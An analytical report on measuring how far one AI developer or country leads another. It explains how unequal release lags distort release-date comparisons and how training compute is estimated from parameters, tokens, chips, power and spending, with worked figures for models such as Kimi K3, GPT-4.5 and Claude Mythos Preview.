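# Using Training-Compute Estimates to Check Release-Date Measures of AI Leads

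## How release dates are used to measure a lead, and why they can mislead

In artificial intelligence, a lead is the time between one developer reaching a level of capability and another reaching the same level. Analysts measure leads between companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and between countries, in practice the United States and China, which produce most of the strongest models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) makes the usual argument that leads matter because AI systems are improving so fast at software engineering, and probably at other work, that a country some months ahead could hold a large strategic advantage.

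Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not when the model reached a given ability. The common estimate is therefore a release-based lead, which is the number of months between the release of the follower's best public model and the release of the leader's earliest public model that is at least as good.

A large language model, the sort of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first goes through pre-training, in which it learns from a very large body of data. Post-training then adds reasoning, skill at particular tasks and the desired behavior. After that, the developer tests the model, builds safeguards around it and decides who may use it. The release lag is the time between the developer finishing a model and the model becoming public, though some models never become public.

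### Putting models on one scale

An analyst needs a common measure to call two models equally good. A single benchmark, which is a fixed set of scored tasks, does not stay useful for long enough. According to *Interpreting ECI*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them.

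The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by fitting a single capability score for each model to results from many benchmarks at once. The statistical method, item response theory, comes from education, where it allows examiners to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, related as follows:

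expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores change around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. It includes a model only if at least four of the model's benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%.

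The ECI fit uses only benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, also uses no information about time or compute, so an analyst can compare ECI scores with release dates or compute without circular reasoning.

A single score hides differences in what models are good at. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and little better than chance on the hard science questions of GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single index cannot rank people above these models on one test and below them on the other, so the post replaces it with four. The ECI measures a lead in general ability, and the follower may be closer in programming, for example, or further behind in cybersecurity.

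### Counting the months

For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and it scores 157.3 in Epoch AI's data as of September 1, 2026. No earlier American record-holder has exactly that score, so the measured lead depends on which of two OpenAI models is used as the starting point. GPT-5.4 Pro, released on March 5 with a score of 158.6, is the first model at least as good as Kimi K3. Counting from its release gives a lead of 133 days, or 4.4 months. Counting from GPT-5.3 Codex, released on February 5 with a score of 156.2, gives 161 days, or 5.3 months.

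scaling01 reports both figures as a bracket but prefers to draw a smooth line through each side's best releases and read off the distance between the lines. That treats both sides alike and shows whether the gap is widening. It also depends on the kind of line the analyst chooses, and it smooths over real breaks in trend. Epoch AI's line for the frontier since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, rises by 14 points a year. It passes Kimi K3's score around February 10, 2026, which makes the gap 5.1 months.

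These figures are less precise than they look. At the frontier's pace of 14 ECI points a year, one point equals about 26 days. The 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, a range equal to more than four months of progress. Scores also change as more benchmark results come in. scaling01 calculated a score of 155.5 for Kimi K3 from the first benchmarks, and the later score is 1.8 points higher, a difference of about 47 days.

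Epoch AI accounted for uncertainty when it compared open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, its analysts took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the record-holding model was not significantly better. They counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of refits on resampled data. The average gap was four months. It would have been six months if they had required the open model's central score to be strictly higher, so the rule for deciding a tie changed the measured gap by two months.

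All of these gaps are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is the time until the follower reaches the leader's current level, and estimating it requires forecasting chips, talent and much else. The two gaps can differ widely. Using trend lines for both, scaling01 estimated that the Chinese frontier was 6.1 months behind on the backward-looking measure, and would take 11 months (90% band 8.7 to 14.4 months) to reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

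Both gaps measure the time between the leader and the follower reaching the same level, but they can differ because the backward gap uses the follower's present level and the forward gap uses the leader's. They would be equal if both sides improved along parallel straight lines. When the leader pulls away, the forward gap is larger.

### The error from unequal release lags

Fix one level of capability. The leader reaches it internally at time t_L and publishes after a lag of d_L. The follower reaches it at t_F and publishes after d_F. The true lead is t_F − t_L, but outsiders see only the publication dates, t_L + d_L and t_F + d_F. Subtracting one from the other gives

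measured lead = (t_F + d_F) − (t_L + d_L)

which is the same as

measured lead = true lead + follower's release lag − leader's release lag

Suppose the leader finishes a model on January 1 and holds it for four months before releasing it on May 1. The follower finishes an equally good model on August 1, seven months after the leader did, and releases it a month later, on September 1. The release dates are four months apart, although the true lead is seven months.

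If the follower had also held its model for four months, it would have published on December 1, and the measured lead would have been the correct seven months. Equal lags cancel, however long they are, so secrecy distorts the measure only when one developer holds its model longer than the other. Release dates can also overstate a lead. If the leader published after one month and the follower after four, the leader would appear to be ten months ahead when its true lead was seven.

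When the true lead is small, release dates can put developers in the wrong order. A developer that is two months ahead but holds its models three months longer than its rival before release will appear to be one month behind.

The formula also bears on trends, which is where I'd expect most of the mistakes to occur.

If a leader starts holding its models for four months before release instead of one, and nothing else changes, its measured lead shrinks by three months and the follower seems to be catching up. scaling01 thinks something like this explains Kimi K3's strong showing, because American companies were holding back their most capable models amid legal uncertainty about releasing them, and longer safety testing could add another month. This is conjecture, since nobody outside the companies has seen when those models were completed. Epoch AI makes a milder claim, that its four-month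 figure may be too low because leading closed developers do not always release their best models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has published enough dates for one model, Claude Mythos Preview, to give a rough idea of the delay before release. The model's *System Card* (2026), the document of test results that accompanies it, describes early signs during training that the model would be unusually capable. Staff spent 24 hours checking that it would not damage internal systems before the company made a first early version available for internal use on February 24, 2026.

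The announcement came 42 days later, on April 7, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organizations that would use the model to find and fix security flaws. Many partners had already been using it for several weeks. Anthropic had no plan to make it generally available, because the same skills would help attackers. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) extended access to about 150 more organizations.

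A related model, Claude Fable 5, reached the public a week after that, on June 9, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, on the same day, but only to vetted partners. Three days later the US government applied export controls to both, and Anthropic suspended access for all users. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

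Strictly speaking, Mythos Preview has no release lag, because it never became public. The lag was 42 days if measured to limited access, 105 days (about three and a half months) if measured to the first release of Fable 5, and 127 days if measured to Fable 5's return.

The longer figures assume that Fable 5 can stand in for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 presents both as configurations of a new model, but that model scores only modestly above Mythos Preview on cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page calls Mythos 5 an update of Mythos Preview. scaling01 guesses that Fable 5 is a smaller model trained on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation.

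The starting date is also uncertain. February 24 is the date of an early version, and scaling01 notes that this may not be the model the system card describes. If Anthropic finished the final version in March, the lag was shorter than it would be if measured from February 24. But the early version may already have had most of the final version's ability, in which case February 24 is the right starting date for measuring a lead, or even a little late.

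The correction also depends on whether one is measuring Anthropic's lead or the American lead. Mythos Preview had no public ECI score, but scaling01 converted a score from Anthropic's in-house variant of the index and got about 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. On April 23 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which Epoch AI scores at 161.7. The public therefore had an American model of roughly that level 58 days after Anthropic's staff did. The lag is 105 days for Anthropic's own lead but only about two months for the American lead, because OpenAI released a comparable model before Anthropic did.

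scaling01 counted the 11-month forward gap from April 7. Starting from February 24 would add 1.4 months. But the internal dates of the other models are unknown, and moving the leader's date alone would trade one bias for another.

### Why compute looks like a remedy

A company can keep a model secret, but it still has to buy chips and house them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists several estimates from November 2026 based on evidence of this hardware and spending, which doesn't depend on when a model is released. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of that year.

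Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Epoch AI lists 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, and 5.0 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. The Grok figure is about 150 times as large, but Epoch AI marks it as speculative. The final training run is the run that produces the model. R&D compute covers all computing for research and training, including experiments and models that the developer never releases.

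Analysts measure stocks of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPU AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e, or about 2.5 H100s per TPU. Real workloads never run at peak speed, and the share they achieve is called utilization.

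A compute-based lead is a lead inferred from how much computing power each side used or had, converted into time. Chips show what a developer was able to train, but not whether it trained such a model or how good the model was. Developers also differ in algorithmic efficiency, the capability they get from a given amount of training compute. Analysts sometimes multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency, measured relative to a fixed reference, to get effective compute. A follower can also save compute by distilling the leader's models. If these differences are small, a large gap in chips alongside a short release-based lead would suggest that the leader is holding back models. If they are large, the same measurements could mean that the follower needed less compute to reach a similar capability.

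## Estimating the training compute of a single model

Developers occasionally publish the number of operations a training run took. Inflection AI reported 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, according to a list of large models that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025. More often, outsiders have to estimate the number, and the largest public collection of estimates is Epoch AI's database of AI models. *Estimation*, a page of the database's documentation, describes three methods. Epoch AI's analysts prefer to count operations from the size of the model and its training data. If they can't, they work from the chips used and how long they ran. If they lack the information for either method, they infer the compute from the model's benchmark scores, which is the least reliable method.

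### Counting operations

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the network multiplies roughly every parameter by some value and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per parameter. During training, the software must then work backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, and this takes another four. The total is six operations per parameter per token:

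training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

If a developer goes through the same data several times, every pass counts.

DeepSeek published both numbers for DeepSeek-V3. The model uses 37 billion parameters on each token, and the company pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, whose network contains many separate blocks, called experts. Each token passes through only a few of them. The formula counts only active parameters because the parameters a token skips require no arithmetic. It is easy to use the total by mistake, and the error can be very large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total but only 104 billion active ones, according to the news site Forkast, so using the total would overstate its compute by a factor of about 27.

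The factor of six is a shortcut. Epoch AI's fuller method adds up the operations in each layer, and its documentation uses the original transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, as an example. The layer-by-layer sum is 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The shortcut gives about 9.5 × 10^18, mainly because it counts the parameters in the table that turns tokens into numbers, which needs almost no arithmetic. That table is a small part of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, so the shortcut works well there.

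### Chips and time

The hardware method needs no information about the model itself:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × training time

Utilization is hard to estimate because developers seldom report it. Epoch AI's *Records*, which describes what the database contains, reports that only 63 of 3,731 models have a value for the standard measure of utilization. Epoch AI puts typical utilization for large training runs at 30–50%, as chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

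Meta's Llama 2-70B is one of the few models on which anyone can try both methods. Meta reported using 1.72 million chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, which each have a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second. At an assumed utilization of 40%, that is 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting operations for 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The results differ by 9% and would match at 43% utilization.

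Only the hardware method is available for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI never published the model's size or the amount of training data. In a study of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI estimated that the company trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably between May and September. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The chip numbers come from an outside estimate and from satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI gave no utilization for this run, so the calculations below use an assumed 35%.

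Low: 40,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.35 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

High: 100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.35 × 165 × 86,400 ≈ 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP

This range is a little too wide, since the cluster and the run are unlikely to have both been at the bottom of their ranges. If the two vary independently and log-normally, the 80% range narrows to roughly 1.3 to 4.0 × 10^26, with a middle value of 2.3 × 10^26. Uncertainty about utilization widens the estimate again. With utilization at 30% in the low calculation and 50% in the high one, the outer limits become 0.9 × 10^26 and 7 × 10^26.

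Sometimes an analyst knows how much a training run cost but not what hardware it used. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At the going rate of about $2 an hour, $30 million would pay for 15 million H100-hours, or 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP at 35% utilization. Epoch AI used the same comments to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The upper end fits a statement by the writer Ethan Mollick, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, that Anthropic told him it would not consider Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 10^26 FLOP model.

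### Reading compute off benchmark scores

Models with more training compute generally score higher on benchmarks, so a model's scores give some indication of its compute. For its mid-2025 list, Epoch AI gathered results for models whose compute it knew, such as Meta's Llama 3 family, and fitted an S-shaped curve relating score to training compute for each benchmark. For a model of unknown compute, it read off the compute that matched the model's score on each curve, then took the median across benchmarks.

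The method was tested by hiding the true training compute of some models and estimating it from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3 405B was 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the true figure was 3.8 × 10^25. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was much further off, at 4.6 × 10^24 against a true figure of 1.0 × 10^24.

The DeepSeek error is what one would expect for an efficient developer, because the curves overestimate the compute of a company that gets more capability out of each operation. Epoch AI held out three Chinese models individually, DeepSeek-V2 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models, and overestimated the compute of all three, by factors of 1.1 to 4.6. Three models is a small sample, but errors in that direction would make the compute gap between American and Chinese developers look smaller than it is.

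Epoch AI tried to limit the problem by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as Llama 3. It also did not apply the curves to some models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro came out later than the others, when developers could get the same performance from less compute, so the curves would probably have overestimated its training compute. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 use extra compute while answering, which may change how their scores relate to training compute.

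Different methods can give very different estimates of a model's training compute. For GPT-4.5, the mid-2025 list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently based on benchmark scores, which is less than a third of the middle value of the hardware-based estimate. Epoch AI's hardware ranges would give a number that low only if the smallest cluster and the shortest run were combined with a utilization of only 21%. The hardware-based estimate deserves more weight because it uses evidence about the training run itself. Using benchmark-based estimates to study how capability depends on compute is also circular, and Epoch AI advises leaving them out of such studies.

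### Confidence labels

Epoch AI gives its records one of three main confidence labels. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI redefined these labels in June 2024 as 90% confidence intervals. "±3×" therefore means that the true value should fall between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate nine times out of ten. The examples of evidence in the table come from Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's figures and definitions.

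| Label | Margin | Range around an estimate of 10^26 FLOP | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | ±3× | 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 | A technical paper giving the number of chips and days |
| Likely | ±10× | 10^25 to 10^27 | A detailed leak, an engineer's remark on a podcast, or the size of a known data center |
| Speculative | ±31× | 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^27 | The compute of other models with similar capabilities |

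An estimate can still be labeled Confident when analysts have to guess utilization, because the usual range of 30–50% is narrow, but other gaps lower the label. MedBERT's developers reported that they trained the medical language model for a week on one V100 chip, but not what kind of arithmetic the chip performed. That could change the estimate fourfold, so it is labeled Likely. A Speculative label often means that the analysts had to supply a credible range for training time or hardware themselves. Epoch AI mentions developers who disclose only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points.

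The label covers the least certain of three recorded values (compute, parameters and dataset size), although compute is usually the least certain anyway.

The labels are not always consistent. Leaked data described in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 would imply that those chips ran at about a third of their peak speed, which is typical. Epoch AI's documentation still gives GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" estimate. The mid-2025 list, which uses slightly different labels, marks it "low-precision" and reserves "speculative" for weaker cases.

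Measuring a lead requires the ratio between two models' compute, and that ratio combines the errors in both estimates. For example, Grok 4's estimated training compute is 150 times DeepSeek-V3's. The Grok 4 estimate is Speculative, while the DeepSeek-V3 estimate meets the criteria for Confident. If the two errors are independent, the 90% interval for the ratio runs from about 4 to about 5,500.

The top of that interval is implausible. A run with 5,500 times the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 would occupy 700,000 H100s for two years at 40% utilization, and Epoch AI's summary of findings gives 700,000 as the size of the largest data center it knew of. Knowing how many chips a developer had can therefore narrow an estimate that the label leaves very wide. Chip counts are harder to use to rule out the bottom of the interval, because a company can always use less compute than it has.

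### Number formats and reinforcement learning

Chips run faster when they work with shorter numbers. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate what several companies' training runs cost, including those of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. They use a peak speed for the Nvidia H800 of 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,513 trillion in 8-bit, so assuming the wrong format would put a compute estimate off by a factor of about 1.5. Even when the format is known, two models with the same number of FLOP may have needed different amounts of chip time, because Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one.

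The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It has the same peak speed but slower memory and connections between chips, so Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 15–35% for ordinary training, lower than Epoch AI's usual range. For the same number of chips and days, the midpoint of their range gives a compute estimate more than a third lower than the midpoint of Epoch AI's. Analysts who treat H800s as H100s will therefore tend to overestimate the compute used in Chinese training runs.

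Reinforcement learning is harder to account for. In this part of post-training, a model attempts a task many times and the developer's software rewards the attempts that succeed. Much of the work is generating text, which uses chips far less fully than ordinary training does. Denain and Wu put utilization at 5–20% in the main text of their article and at 1–10% in its appendix, without explaining the difference. Suppose a cluster spends half its time on pre-training at 35% utilization and the other half on reinforcement learning at 5%. Its average utilization is 20%, so assuming 35% throughout would overstate the FLOP by 75%.

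Counting operations has the same problem. The factor of six applies to tokens the model learns from, while generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. Developers rarely say how many tokens their models generated in post-training.

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, so leaving out post-training changed the total by about 1%. Around September 2024, developers found ways to make much more post-training worthwhile. The article cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1% of pre-training compute to the same amount in eight months, and growth would then have to slow because post-training would be taking up much of the budget. A count based only on pre-training tokens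 could therefore miss a large part of a recent reasoning model's training compute.

### Training data from a larger model

Developers sometimes use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI leaves open whether the smaller model's training compute should then include the compute used to train the larger one.

An estimate of a model's training compute can change about tenfold depending on whether it includes the training of another model that generated its data. Suppose a large model with 500 billion active parameters took 10^26 FLOP to train, and it writes a trillion tokens of data for a small model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train. Generating the tokens takes 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 10^24 FLOP, which raises the small model's total by 10%. Including the large model's own training as well raises the total to about 11 times the original figure.

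DataHub, a site that hosts a copy of Epoch AI's database, has separate columns for training compute and for the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Separating them seems right, because which figure to use depends on the question. If a developer trained a large model itself and used it to generate data for a small one, the large model's training was part of the compute needed to produce the small model's abilities. A follower that bought the data from a rival's model paid only for the generation. The smaller figure, which excludes the large model's training, then correctly describes what the follower spent, but it would be a poor guide to what the follower could have achieved on its own.

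Outsiders usually can't tell which of these happened. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### What developers disclose

Every method except benchmark imputation relies on facts about the training run, and developers are publishing fewer of them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect changes to the indicators and to the set of companies, but the scores of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI all fell too.

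Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The index has nine indicators for it, including the amount used in the final training run, the amount including experiments, and the type and number of chips. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP for its model in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025, even though it was one of the three highest scorers overall.

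Companies that release a model's parameters for download may disclose little else about it. Wan and colleagues found that three of the most influential such companies, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30 out of 100 for transparency. An analyst can find the number of active parameters in a downloadable model, but still needs the company to say how many tokens it was trained on.

Only 1,429 of the 3,731 models in the database have a figure for training compute. Coverage is better among important models, but still far from complete. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted 70 notable base models from 2023, of which 44 had a known or estimated figure.

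The mid-2025 list contains 33 models that Epoch AI believed had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Nine of the estimates are high-precision, 14 low-precision and 10 speculative. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made 19 of the 33 models, and none of those 19 has a high-precision estimate. Eight of those 19 have no numerical estimate, only a judgment that they probably passed the threshold. Epoch AI estimated 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's largest model at the time. It started from a rough estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reasoned upwards to Claude Sonnet 4, which may have been a scaled-up version of that model, and then to the larger Opus 4.

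### The flagship models of 2026

Epoch AI appears to have published no training-compute estimate for any flagship model of 2026, American or Chinese. These models include Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K3, which were used for the lead estimates in the previous section. Epoch AI aims to add major models to its database within two weeks of release, but a model can have an entry without a compute figure.

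In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its main findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The summary may be somewhat out of date, since it covers 3,200 models and the database had grown to more than 3,700. Even so, someone had probably trained a larger model in the 14 months after Grok 4 came out. According to the same summary, frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, and a model on that trend would have reached roughly 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026.

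Any estimates for the closed American models will probably be Speculative, as they were for Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4, unless there is evidence about a particular cluster, as there was for GPT-4.5. The Chinese models are easier to estimate because their active parameter counts, one of the two inputs to the counting formula, are already public. Forkast gives 104 billion active parameters for Kimi K3 and 95 billion for Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 model. If Moonshot pre-trained Kimi K3 on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3, the run took 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and twice as many tokens would make it 1.8 × 10^25. A token count from Moonshot would replace that guess with a fairly precise figure for pre-training, but the figure would still exclude post-training.

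## Estimating a developer's total compute from chips, power and spending

An analyst who cannot estimate the compute used to train a particular model can still estimate how much computing power its developer had. Epoch AI's four linked datasets on chip sales, chip owners, chip users and large data centers can help with this.

### Chips sold, owned and used

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Many of those chips were not yet running, because Nvidia and other vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer. That customer may be a server assembler, and the finished servers then have to be installed in a data center. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that installation took it about three months. If chips typically took three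 months to go from sale to operation, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running at the end of 2025, or about 12 million if they took six months.

Most of these chips belong to companies that rent them out or have many other uses for them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and Chinese companies just over 5%. Google alone has about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, so a ranking by ownership would put two of the strongest developers near the bottom. It would also overstate the compute Google and Meta devote to developing AI, because they use many of their chips for outside customers, advertising and other products.

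The legal owner of the chips a developer uses may not be a technology company. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes AI XPV Platform, a company that exists to borrow money from investors, buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years.

An estimate of a developer's lead should count the chips it can train on, whether or not it owns them, and that number can change quickly. Until May 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis served the company's own AI developer, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Then Anthropic, a rival developer, rented all of it, about 280,000 H100e, along with part of Colossus 2. Either side can cancel the arrangement on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX share prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes.

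Epoch AI counts a chip as used if a developer rents it or a parent company allocates it to the developer, even if the chip sometimes sits idle. The count includes chips used for serving customers, research and training.

### OpenAI at the end of 2025

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its total capacity over several years. It reported this capacity as electrical power, which rose from 0.2 GW in late 2023 to 0.6 GW in late 2024 and 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert the 2025 figure into a number of chips.

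OpenAI's 1.9 GW figure could refer to either IT power or facility power. IT power is the peak draw of the servers and network equipment. Facility power also includes cooling and other overheads, and the documentation allows for it to be 1.1 to 1.7 times as high. Epoch AI's model assigns a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power, partly because the industry usually quotes IT power and partly because the other reading would leave OpenAI with just over 1 million H100e, which seemed too few. The second reason would be weak on its own, but OpenAI's spending also points to a larger fleet. After small allowances for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's figure, the model's central estimate of IT power is 1,950 MW.

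The number of H100e a megawatt can power depends on the kind of chip. An H100 draws 1,275 watts including its share of the server, or about 1,450 watts with network and other equipment, so a megawatt supports about 690 of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 chips draw about 2,090 watts each, but each provides as much compute as 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt supports about 1,210 H100e. OpenAI's 1,950 MW would power 1.3 million H100e if all its chips were H100s, or 2.4 million if they were all GB200s.

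OpenAI hasn't published its mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling at the time, leaving out versions for the Chinese market and allowing a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. The delay matters because Nvidia began selling the GB200's generation, Blackwell, only around the end of 2024. The longer chips took to install, the fewer Blackwells OpenAI had running by the end of 2025. The central estimate works out at roughly 890 H100e per megawatt:

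1,950 MW × 890 H100e per MW ≈ 1.74 million H100e

The 90% interval runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The estimate probably excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, and including them could raise it by up to about 25%.

Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from its spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI used those totals to estimate the company's rate of spending at the end of each year, then divided that rate by the market price of an H100-equivalent (H100e) hour. This gives 1.64 million H100e (interval 1.14 million to 2.41 million) for the end of 2025, 6% below the estimate from power.

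The two estimates agree less well for the end of 2024, when power gives 384,000 H100e (276,000 to 485,000) and spending gives 506,000 (297,000 to 773,000). If OpenAI's spending grew at a steady rate across the two years, it was spending about $10 billion a year at the end of 2024 and $24 billion a year at the end of 2025. Dividing these rates by the fleets estimated from power gives a price of about $3.00 per H100e-hour for 2024 and $1.60 for 2025. The 2025 price is close to what long contracts cost that year, but the 2024 price is above the market rate, since one-year H100 rentals fell from $3 in 2023 to the low $2 range in 2024. OpenAI mostly rents on long contracts, so it may still have been paying 2023 prices. Or its spending may have risen late in 2025, in which case the steady-growth assumption overstates the rate at the end of 2024.

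Epoch AI relies on the power figures because OpenAI disclosed them directly and the spending method needs more assumptions. The two methods give similar estimates of the fleet's size in 2025, but OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold during the year according to the power estimates and 3.2-fold according to the spending estimates.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has published no comparable power figure for 2025. The best-known estimate comes from a memo OpenAI sent its investors in April 2026, which Kim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI put Anthropic at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own 1.9 GW. According to Quartz (2026), both companies were preparing to go public and OpenAI was arguing that Anthropic was short of compute, so OpenAI had an obvious reason to understate Anthropic's capacity.

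Spending suggests a much wider gap. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI spent. So the estimate from a rival is higher than the one based on spending, even though the rival had a motive to understate Anthropic's capacity.

Epoch AI builds its estimate on the memo but allows for larger errors than it does with OpenAI's own figure. It takes Anthropic's IT power to be between 1.0 and 1.9 GW, with a central value of 1,377 MW. Anthropic rents Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and Epoch AI assumes that a type called Trainium2 draws about 52% of the power. Trainium2 provides around 750 H100e per megawatt, against about 980 for the rest of the fleet. The blend comes to 865:

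1,377 MW × 865 H100e per MW ≈ 1.19 million H100e

The interval runs from 842,000 to 1.72 million. The central figure is 68% of OpenAI's, below the 74% estimated from power alone, because Trainium2 does less work per watt than Blackwell. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

Epoch AI lists several possible reasons for the conflict with the spending figures. Anthropic's capacity may have grown mostly late in the year, in which case the annual total would understate its year-end capacity. Its chips may be cheaper or less power-efficient than OpenAI's, or the companies may do their accounts differently.

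A late surge in spending probably explains only a small part of the gap. If Anthropic's spending grew steadily from $2.5 billion in 2024, it would have reached an annual rate of $10.8 billion by the end of 2025. Anthropic reportedly spent around $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or $12 billion a year, which is close to that path. At the $1.60 an hour that OpenAI seems to have paid, $10.8 billion a year would rent about 770,000 H100e, which is below the low end of Epoch AI's interval. To rent 1.19 million for the same amount, Anthropic would have needed a price of about $1.03 an hour, a discount of roughly a third.

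A discount of that size is plausible for a company that mostly avoids Nvidia chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that one recent TPU costs its owner 44% less per hour than Nvidia's GB200, which has similar speed.

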